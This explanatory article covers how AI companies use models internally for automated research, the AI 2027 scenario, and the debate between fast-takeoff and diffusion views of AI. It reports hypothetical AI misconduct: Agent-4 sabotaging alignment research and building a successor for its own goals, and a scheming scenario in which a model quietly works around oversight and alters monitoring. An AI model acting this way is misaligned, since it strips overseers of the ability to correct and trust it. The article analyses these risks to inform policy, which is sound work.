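# Oversight of AI companies' internal development in fast-takeoff policy proposals

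## Internal deployment and automated AI research

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, for work such as AI research, whether or not outsiders can also use the model. Regulators have mostly given it little attention. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this to assumptions inherited from product law, where obligations begin once a product reaches the market. A number of forecasters and policy researchers think that is too late for AI, because companies first use their strongest models for their own research, which produces the next models. Their proposals include requiring companies to disclose what their internal models can do and to make a reasoned safety argument for using a powerful model internally, legally protecting employees who report dangers, and having governments track how much AI research AI systems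 now carry out. Other writers expect AI to change the world slowly, as businesses and people adopt it, and consider some of these measures unnecessary or premature.

### From training to use by staff

The companies at issue are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of others that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Developers first train a neural network to predict enormous amounts of text, then train it to follow instructions. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for passing them, to make it better at jobs such as writing working code. Training has no clear end point because developers keep updating a model on new data or retraining parts of it, and staff may be using early versions during this process.

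Anthropic staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in spring 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic ran a new 24-hour review for signs of misalignment before letting staff use the model more broadly as an agent. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals or follows rules other than those its developers intended, and an agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks of many steps on its own. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues noted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025).

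In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", apparently stronger than the best model it was selling, which staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release it and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions like this (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). By November, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use only, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

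Companies may also have commercial reasons to hold models back. Stix and colleagues argued that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a company able to automate them might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it, and would also keep the model from rivals. This was a forecast, and the debate Mills describes is not good evidence that companies are already withholding models for competitive gain, because that debate is about safety.

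Much of the work these models do inside AI companies is AI research. Automated AI research means AI systems designing, coding, running and analysing the experiments that produce better AI, and by late 2026 companies have partly achieved it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every human workday. Before June, that ratio was below one. Researchers delegate coding, the monitoring of training runs and a good deal of technical troubleshooting. They still choose what to work on, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. Humans also stepped in to steer the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

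Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, of June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it had isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. In another trial, Claude agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable, compared with about 23% for two human researchers. However, humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

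### Two definitions

Researchers disagree about what internal deployment covers. Stix and colleagues define it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the word "exclusively". Their test is whether the model performs privileged tasks, meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. The tasks they list are AI research and development, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, and maintaining the core infrastructure.

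A company might sell a coding model to the public and also use it to edit the code for training its successor. Under the exclusive-use definition, the model counts as internally deployed only until its public release, even though its job inside the company does not change, while under the privileged-task definition it counts throughout. The case is plausible, since Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, a coding product, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

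Whether the exclusive-use definition covers the copy connected to the company's training code depends on how one counts systems. Stix and colleagues apply the definition to AI *systems*, which they take to include prompts and connected databases as well as the trained model. A defender of the definition could fairly argue that the copy is a separate system, one that no customer can use. Kwon and Casper seem to have something like this in mind, since their first example is Claude Code, a commercial product, configured to work on Anthropic's private code. But a company that wanted to report less could count systems in whatever way suited it.

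The privileged-task definition also leaves out models that are unavailable outside the company and do no privileged work inside it, such as one that staff use only to draft sales letters. Such a model could still do great harm if someone stole it. Charnock and colleagues would classify it separately as an "unreleased model", a category whose particular danger is that outsiders can hardly judge what a thief would get. They expect that most unreleased models in actual use will do privileged work anyway. Their definition is better for overseeing automated research because a model's influence on its successors does not depend on whether customers can also buy it.

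### How internal use differs from public use

Developers train the public version of a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and set terms of use. Kwon and Casper write that researchers inside the company often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research and the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers. Stix and colleagues add that safeguards often reduce capability, so there is pressure to loosen them when capability is the goal. They admitted in 2025 that this was partly guesswork because outsiders could see so little. Since then, however, companies have described real internal safeguards, including monitors that can halt an agent in the middle of a task.

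Permissions differ even more. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, but an internal research agent may read the company's private code, change experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Employees with the right access can also rewrite its standing instructions. Stix and colleagues sort such permissions into reading, writing and executing, and warn that an internal model could hold all three over its own training and oversight mechanisms, or over those of its successors. A fault in an internal model could therefore be worse than the same fault in a product. Charnock and colleagues point out that a misaligned or compromised model with these permissions could corrupt safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the data that trains the next model.

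Once a model is on sale, customers complain about it, academics test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. Internal use produces no such signals, and regulators learn of it mainly when the company chooses to tell them. Internal systems also lack the fixed versions that customers demand. A company may continuously retrain them and change what they are connected to, so an assessment can become outdated without a new release to signal the change.

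The company's own staff therefore have to find the faults, and pre-deployment tests do not find all of them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks exposed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour also appeared during monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review. Both episodes can be read as successes for careful internal trials, since staff caught the problems before any customer encountered them. But staff were already using the models for real work by then, and outsiders know about the problems because the companies chose to publish.

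### The progress multiplier

Forecasters usually express how much AI speeds up AI research as a "progress multiplier". The term comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its models for its own research. The multiplier is the number of weeks a company would need without AI help to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes a week and a half of ordinary progress each week.

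The multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for turning computing power into capability. *AI 2027* attributes about half of overall AI progress to algorithms, and the rest comes from more computing power. So if computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up overall progress by about a quarter.

The multiplier includes the time that experiments take to run, so an AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a researcher but waits just as long for results does not produce a multiplier of 100. The multiplier also measures speed relative to the progress human researchers would make on their own. Suppose the computing cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been halving every year, and the multiplier jumps to 100. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits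 after five to ten more years, the AI systems would hit the same limits after roughly 18 to 37 days.

Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If this speedup is roughly the same quantity as the multiplier in *AI 2027*, the real multiplier was between 1 and 2. In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 by January 2027. The real figure was therefore not far off the fictional one, but it is little evidence of whether the later, steeper part of the curve will follow.

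Much larger figures are also cited, but they measure other things. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Faster coding does not translate fully into faster research. OpenAI explained that as agents take over the tasks they are good at, the least automatable tasks take up more of researchers' effort and begin to limit how fast research can go, and that computing power is a separate limit.

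### Two views of what comes next

On the fast-takeoff view, automated AI research could take AI from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or a few years. This rapid rise, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, is called an intelligence explosion. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a team that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, describes the view in detail. In their scenario, AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks during 2027. The authors called that pace roughly their median guess and thought one up to five times slower or faster was plausible. In November 2025 they added a note saying that they do not know exactly when AI of human-level generality will arrive, and that 2027 had been their single most likely year, with their medians somewhat later.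 The scenario has two endings, one with a race and one with a slowdown. The authors say it aims to predict accurately and is "not a recommendation or exhortation". The policy proposals come from their other writing and from groups that share their concerns.

The diffusion view holds that AI's main effects will come over decades as people and organisations adopt it, as happened with electricity. Its standard statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they reject fast takeoff. They think AI may take over more and more of AI research, though probably gradually, and that inventions must still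 be turned into products and become part of people's habits before they change much. They therefore see benefits and risks as arising mainly from deployment rather than development. Internal deployment is hard to classify in these terms, because a model that rewrites its maker's training code is doing development work but is already deployed, with real permissions and consequences if it goes wrong.

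## The argument against a secret intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion inside a company would be hard to see from outside, and some people who expect one, including Daniel Kokotajlo, think this is a large part of the danger. Kokotajlo and his co-authors described such an explosion in *AI 2027*, and in the same month he published an essay arguing that no company should carry one out in secret.

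### Secrecy in the *AI 2027* scenario

In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain starts withholding information from the public well before it has superhuman AI. Safety researchers had for years considered the ability to automate AI research the most important dangerous capability, because internal use could speed up research until people could no longer follow it. OpenBrain cites the same danger as a reason for secrecy.

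By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of the company's algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that the model, if it escaped, might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, though the tests don't show whether it would. OpenBrain cites these dangers as its reason for not releasing Agent-2. AI 2027 evidently treats this as partly an excuse, since it puts the word "responsibly" in quotation marks and notes that the company would rather use the model on its own research and is still getting large returns from training it further.

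OpenBrain lets about 250 people know everything Agent-2 can do. Two hundred are staff, including 140 who work on making models more capable and ten who work on alignment. The other fifty are officials from the White House and a few federal agencies, with nobody from Congress. Chinese spies inside the company also know, and China steals the model in February. Britain's AI institute knows nothing about Agent-2, because OpenBrain promised to share models before "deployment" but defined that as external deployment only. In May, when the government requires security clearances, the company sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might blow the whistle.

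The public learns of some progress in July, when OpenBrain announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI) and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of the model it uses internally. But people first hear of Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, in October, when a whistleblower leaks an internal memo to the *New York Times*. The memo gives evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company, including signs that it has been sabotaging alignment research. Congress issues subpoenas, allied governments demand a pause, and the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

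By then OpenBrain is making about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. The committee hears from researchers who want to stop using Agent-4, and from executives who reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that the leading Chinese project is only two months behind. In the ending where the race continues, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor to serve its own goals.

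### Kokotajlo's essay

A story can't establish that any of this is likely. Kokotajlo made the argument directly in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which came from the forecasting group behind the scenario. By AGI he means an AI at least as good as the best human specialists at every cognitive task, and he thinks there is a good chance that someone will train one this decade. His reasoning comes down to four premises:

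1. AI companies will use their strongest models first for AI research inside the company, to build still stronger ones.
2. By default, only a small group will know what those models can do.
3. A group that small is likely to miss misalignment, or to misuse the power the models give it.
4. Openness would add little to the race between developers, because rivals, above all China, will find out anyway.

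He concludes that chief executives should publicly promise not to train AGI in secret, and that reporting rules should make it impossible to do so without breaking the promise. He says he is not confident in the argument, but is more confident in it than in any particular remedy.

Kokotajlo used to hold nearly the opposite view. He thought openness would set off an intense race, which would be won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power, and that the best protection was for good people to get there first. He now thinks the race is largely happening anyway. He also thinks his old idea of openness was too simple, because there are options between total secrecy and publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network, which anyone could then copy and run). The public could know what the best systems can do, and outside scientists could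 study them, without terrorists having a copy. He also decided that he had not taken the concentration of power seriously enough, since even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse the power AGI gave them.

His main historical comparison is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The project worked hard to stay hidden from Congress, partly for fear that Congress would cut off its money. It managed to hide from Congress, which was supposed to hold it to account, but not from the adversary, the Soviet Union.

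Kokotajlo also recalls the physicists who worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued and concluded that it was safe. He expects AGI developers to have arguments with similar stakes, but with fewer calculations and more speculation. He also expects them to include hardly any outside experts, since each one could leak information.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is a good warning about who finds out, but it is less useful for judging how long an AI company could keep an intelligence explosion secret. A wartime government backed the project, whereas an AI company has customers, investors and employees who can leave for a competitor.

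### How long companies hold models back

In the essay, Kokotajlo guessed that the public typically hears about a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. The cases known in 2025 fit this reasonably well. OpenAI's six months with GPT-4 fall in the middle of the range. Stix and colleagues add that OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech-generating model, in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024. They also cite an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

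The best-documented case from 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic opened an early version to its staff on 24 February, according to its *System Card* (2026). On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported the model's existence after seeing descriptions that Anthropic had mistakenly left in a publicly accessible data store. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 9 June, it released the same underlying model for general use as Fable 5, with safeguards that hand risky requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Outsiders therefore learned of the model through an accidental leak 30 days after staff gained access, while the planned announcement came after six weeks and general release after fifteen.

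Six weeks is well under Kokotajlo's three months, but he counts from when the capability first exists, and Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of very strong capabilities during training, before the February date. Fifteen weeks to general release is within his range, but he was estimating the time to an announcement.

His first premise also concerns what companies do with their best models in the meantime. Practice now largely matches the forecast, since AI agents do a good deal of the research work at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but this has not led to runaway progress. Anthropic's threshold for alarm is AI that compresses two years of progress into one. The company concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross that threshold, and that the unusually large jump in the model's abilities had causes other than AI-accelerated research. But it was less confident in this conclusion than it had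 been for any earlier model.

From the outside, Anthropic's decision in April resembles OpenBrain's decision about Agent-2. Each company withheld its best model from the public, citing the danger, and kept using it internally. Unlike OpenBrain, Anthropic named a specific danger, which was that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It also published more than 240 pages about the model when it announced the decision, and in August it disclosed the existence of its unreleased Model 2.

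Companies were quick to publish their models' mathematical results in the autumn. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis late on Sunday 15 November. Golden (2026) reported for the Associated Press that he messaged the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about his "ability to announce", because the company was about to make its stock market debut, and that he published the proof that Friday, the day after the debut. By Saturday, independent mathematicians had run the proof through several checking programs and confirmed every step, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

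A company waited only five days to disclose a proof of the best-known open problem in mathematics, but that delay shows little about how long it had been using the model behind the proof. Companies also want people to see a proof, whereas a better way of training models is worth more if competitors never hear of it. The proof is therefore good evidence that companies will not hide everything their strongest models can do, but poor evidence about whether they would hide an ability to do AI research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion.

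### How many people would know

All of these gaps have closed. Nobody outside a company can measure a gap that is still open, so the record is biased towards short gaps and companies that disclose more.

AI development in 2026 did not look much like OpenBrain's silo. Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely, and some customers were testing it before the company announced it. Government bodies and other outside groups tested it too. Mills had more than two dozen sources for an account of the November debate.

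Kokotajlo's prediction is mainly about a later stage, though, and he gives reasons to expect a change. He expects companies to tighten security, separate their teams from one another, and need fewer people. He also expects their leaders to fear that the public will turn against them, that competitors will race harder, and that the government might shut them down. He contrasts an automated AGI project with Google's Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, its work on drone imagery for the Pentagon. Many Google employees opposed these projects once they learned of them. AI agents don't have friends at other companies, and their owner can read everything they write. Replacing most of a project's researchers with agents would remove most of the people who might have told outsiders about it.

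Outsiders have been able to follow AI progress partly by watching for new data centres and large purchases of chips. Stix and colleagues point out that an intelligence explosion could come almost entirely from better software running on machines the company already has, so there might be no visible warning. Kokotajlo says he could be wrong about all this if training AGI meant learning continuously from millions of customers, which would be difficult to hide.

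Kokotajlo expects companies to tell part of the government, because doing so protects them if an employee goes public. A president who has been told nothing may take fright and shut the project down. But if the company has already briefed him and asked for his help in keeping a dangerous technology from China, his first thought will be that the employee is a traitor. If Kokotajlo is right, briefing the White House adds a few dozen people to those who know about the project and makes it harder for anyone else to find out. *AI 2027* follows this pattern, and the pattern is a reason not to treat a private briefing for the executive branch as sufficient oversight.

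### What a small group could miss or misuse

Stix and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Apollo Research, worked out two scenarios that bear on Kokotajlo's third premise, one about losing control of the AI and one about people using it to gain power.

In the loss-of-control scenario, a company gives a model the broad task of improving AI research. The model does well, perhaps cutting the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it more resources and autonomy. Then it meets obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal checks and people trying to alter its goal. Each time the model quietly works around an obstacle, its research goes better, so training in effect rewards the evasion. Gaining resources and avoiding oversight gradually become goals that the model pursues whatever the task. Stix and colleagues call this scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that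 an AI's developers did not intend. A model that schemes well also hides its scheming, so by the time someone notices, copies of it may be running throughout the company, and it may have altered the monitoring systems and the training of its successors.

The weakest step in the scenario is the claim that training rewards evasion. This happens only if evasion helps the model score well and the people checking its work fail to catch it. When Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025, researchers had seen only incompetent scheming, and only in controlled tests. Secrecy matters to the scenario mostly because of the speed of development. A company that replaces its research model as soon as it has a better one leaves its staff little time to examine each version, and if the project is secret, no outsiders are examining it either.

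Kokotajlo argues more abstractly that some alignment failures lead an AI to stop people from noticing and fixing them. He expects a hurried, largely automated project to produce at least a few such failures, and one could be enough once people trust a system more capable than they are. He predicts that the most likely outcome is a misaligned AI that the people in charge believe is aligned. The probabilities he gives in a footnote are rough. He assigns a combined 40% to four kinds of misalignment, but he also assigns probabilities to categories missing from his list, and the total is 95%.

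Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview somewhat supports the idea that a company's own staff will miss problems. Besides the behaviour that the 24-hour review missed, the system card acknowledges problems in the company's safety processes that were discovered only after staff had used the model. It describes Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model the company had trained, but warns that the same methods could easily be inadequate for significantly more advanced systems.

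*AI 2027* supports this premise less than one might expect. OpenBrain's researchers notice that something is wrong with Agent-4, even with only about ten alignment specialists in the silo. The failure comes later, when the committee votes to carry on because its members fear losing to China. By then the newspapers and Congress have learned of the evidence, so it isn't obvious that more outside experts would have changed the result.

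Kokotajlo partly concedes this in his essay, writing that under his proposals the same small, biased group would still make the decisions, though with a wider range of voices in the discussion. The scenario makes a better case for *early* openness. If the public had known about Agent-2 in January, when AI was tripling the pace of research, people would have had nine months to argue about it before October. Instead, the argument began when AI was already speeding up research about 50-fold.

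Stix and colleagues' other scenario could happen even with an obedient AI, which might be worse than a misaligned one. Coups have traditionally needed many people, any of whom could refuse to take part or reveal the plan, but a small group with highly advanced AI might not need them. In Stix and colleagues' example, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's newest system. They may begin with harmless purposes but drift into using it to write persuasive material, find people's psychological weaknesses and plan complicated schemes, leaving little of the paper trail that ordinary corporate abuse does. Power might also shift without anybody intending it, if governments came to depend on the company's AI for strategic work and advice. Kokotajlo suggests a further motive for keeping power, since people who made reckless decisions on the way to AGI may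 fear a trial if they give up control and may ask their AIs how to avoid one.

A secret seizure of power requires AI that surpasses top experts in areas such as political persuasion, military command and hacking. AI is probably closest to that level in hacking, given what Mythos Preview could already do to operating systems. The other capabilities are speculative. But secrecy more clearly adds to the danger here than in the loss-of-control scenario, because outsiders can't resist a seizure of power they don't know is under way, while they may or may not be good at spotting a scheming model.

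In January 2025 the AI evaluation organisation METR published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which makes a more modest argument that doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or a coup. Most safety testing happens just before release. That suits cars and children's toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful model can endanger other people while it is still in the laboratory. Someone may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended. A company can end the risk of internal misuse by no longer using the model, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology have to take strong security measures long before deployment. METR wants the same for developers of models that could automate AI research or help to build advanced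 biological weapons.

METR argues that secrecy makes matters worse because companies then impose these risks on people who don't know about them and haven't agreed to them. This seems to be the hardest part of the case against secrecy to reject, because it holds however fast AI improves. METR grants that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection, since thieves are less likely to go after something they haven't heard of.

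### Whether disclosure speeds up rivals

If a company announces that its model can do most of a researcher's job, its competitors learn that this can be done and roughly when it became possible. They may shift people and computing power towards the same goal, and investors may give them more money to do it. Kokotajlo once opposed openness for this reason. He now argues that rivals will be racing about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and that company leaders and the executive branch are prone to exaggerate the harm disclosure would do. He thinks the Chinese government will very likely know the main facts from spying and hacking, and notes that Stalin was better informed about the Manhattan Project than Congress was. He also argues that much of the remaining information, such as a company's reasons for thinking its model safe, would not help anyone race faster.

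This answer works better for China than for other American companies, which have no intelligence service to tell them what a competitor is doing and so may learn something new from an announcement. For these companies, Kokotajlo has only the claim that everyone is already racing nearly as fast as they can. That claim is in tension with one of the motives he gives for secrecy, which is that companies fear their competitors will race harder. He can hold both views if the companies' leaders are mistaken about their competitors, and they may be, but they are also the people who know the race best.

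There is little evidence either way. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result in November, two months after OpenAI released its own. OpenAI's announcement may have spurred on a competitor, or the two groups may have been working on the same famous problem all along.

Even for China, the premise depends on how good the companies' security is, and Kokotajlo expects that security to improve. In *AI 2027*, the American government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the last Chinese spy in August 2027. By then Beijing has learned the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, but after that it would learn something new from a public announcement. Publishing would therefore reveal more to China as the companies' security improves.

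How much companies would give away also depends on what they publish. Announcing that a model can run experiments unaided gives competitors a goal, but publishing the training method would help them reach it. Kokotajlo mainly asks companies to reveal what their models can do and why they believe them safe. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because he would also let thousands of outside researchers use the internal models under monitoring, and a competitor could learn more from that than from a list of test scores.

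### Whether competition forces early release

Competition might also prevent a secret intelligence explosion without any new rules. Companies fund expensive frontier AI development with revenue and investors' money, and a company that withholds its best model may lose customers to one that doesn't. On this view, no developer could keep its progress secret for long.

Competition limits how far the public's knowledge can fall behind the leading company's capabilities. As long as the leader has close rivals, their products show roughly what it could do some months earlier. In *AI 2027*, the other American companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain, and in July 2027 they release systems that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. But OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a weaker model that still beats everything else on the market, and keeps the full Agent-3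 for its own research.

The record so far is mixed. The model underlying Mythos Preview became generally available as Fable 5 within four months of its first wide internal use, as the objection predicts, but Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2 generally. Stix and colleagues expect that companies will eventually gain more from using their best models than from selling them, which would weaken the commercial pressure to release. They also point to Safe Superintelligence, a company that says it plans to make only one product, a safe superintelligence. It would therefore probably never release earlier systems.

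A delay of a few months also hides more progress when research is faster. Suppose the public is six months behind the company. If AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic research by 1.5, the company makes what would ordinarily be nine months of progress in that time. With a multiplier of 3, it makes eighteen months' worth. *AI 2027* gives a multiplier of 10 for June 2027, which would mean five years' worth unless the research runs into diminishing returns first.

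Stix and colleagues make a similar calculation and get a lower figure. They assume that algorithms normally improve threefold a year, so that a given level of performance takes a third as much computing power a year later. They then suppose that AI triples the rate of progress, which they take to mean a ninefold improvement a year. Since 9<sup>0.5</sup> = 3, the company makes a normal year's progress in six months. But if tripling the rate means fitting three years of progress into one, as it does in *AI 2027*, the improvement is 3<sup>3</sup>, or 27-fold, a year, and a normal year's progress takes four months.

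Writers who take the diffusion view doubt that automated research will lead to superintelligence, and nothing in the 2026 record shows a research speed multiplier anywhere near 10. As long as research moves at roughly its present speed, competition probably keeps the public fairly well informed. If research sped up as much as Kokotajlo fears, the same delay of a few months would hide several years of progress at today's pace.

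## Why the diffusion view places the risk outside the lab

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that several years of hidden AI progress at a company would change much outside it until people used the new models. Their argument combines five claims. First, AI methods may improve quickly, but people adopt the resulting applications slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. Second, AI that improved its own design would still face limits in the outside world, such as the years it takes to test a drug. Third, even a very capable system has only the power that people let it have. Fourth, people hand over consequential work only after a system has proved reliable at lesser tasks, so a dangerous system should normally be detected early. Fifth, a very capable model might still turn on its developers, but further research might show this risk to be zero. If all five claims hold,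 a regulator with limited staff should focus on hospitals, banks and power companies before it looks at an AI company's research servers. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accordingly endorse regulators' emphasis on how people use AI over how companies develop it, with exceptions such as transparency requirements.

The fullest response is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. It also answers the diffusion view on its own terms.

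### How fast people adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as large language models, from the applications companies build with them and from people's adoption of those applications. Methods can improve very quickly, but adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations change how they work. The pair's main precedent is electricity, which barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric power until they redesigned their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

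Adoption is even slower where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They think caution is sensible here. Epic, a hospital software company, built a sepsis prediction tool that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly "predicting" sepsis that a doctor had already spotted.

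The AI Futures Project replies that these are the most conservative adopters and the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital needs meetings, money and training to install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Because a chatbot is so general, people can fit it into their work without waiting for their institutions.

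Narayanan and Kapoor answered in a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that people who cite such figures confuse access with use, and that what matters is how long people use AI and what for. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The 76% and the 12% come from different surveys, and "clinical decisions" could cover many kinds of use.

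Adoption figures from 2026 mostly fit the diffusion view. In December, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported Census Bureau survey results showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI and that use at work is rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. Adoption has been fast for a technology most people first encountered four years earlier, but much too gradual to be a sudden transformation of the economy.

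National averages are weak evidence about a danger that could begin with a single user, though. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, accepted part of this point in May 2026. They explained that slow adoption supports their argument about jobs, while their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Neither an attacker nor a misaligned research agent that already has access to its developer's code has to wait for an organisation to change its workflows. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon upend the labour market, but a much weaker reason to think an AI company's internal research is safe.

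### Limits that better design cannot remove

Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which then builds better AI, with people no longer needed at any step. The AI Futures Project treats it as the main disagreement and was surprised to find so little about it in *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in the AI as Normal Technology guide that they don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because there are bottlenecks outside the computer to building and deploying powerful AI, and better technical design cannot remove them.

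Narayanan gave examples in a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Clinical trials, which can need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, are often the hard part of developing the cancer treatments people expect from superintelligence. Some tasks have limits that no intelligence can overcome. No system could forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because weather is chaotic, and Narayanan thinks a surprising number of tasks are similar. Other obstacles include regulation and the unwritten knowledge inside professions, which models can't learn until somebody makes it available to them.

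He also thinks people use "recursive self-improvement" to describe very different achievements. A company might mean that a model proposed many small changes to its own design, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked, which researchers have done with simpler software for years. The company might instead mean that AI had replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. He expects near-term self-improvement to help most with qualities a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. Creativity is much harder to check, so he expects slower progress there.

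In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which scientists connect unrelated fields, though he allowed that there might be a few counterexamples in narrow areas, such as the Erdős problems in mathematics. His general claim became harder to maintain in November, when a mathematician at Anthropic worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and, as Williams reported, independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer. But proofs are among the easiest kinds of creative work to check, so the result fits Narayanan's broader distinction fairly well. AI research lies somewhere in between, because a computer can check whether a change lowers the cost of training but not whether an unfashionable idea deserves five years of work.

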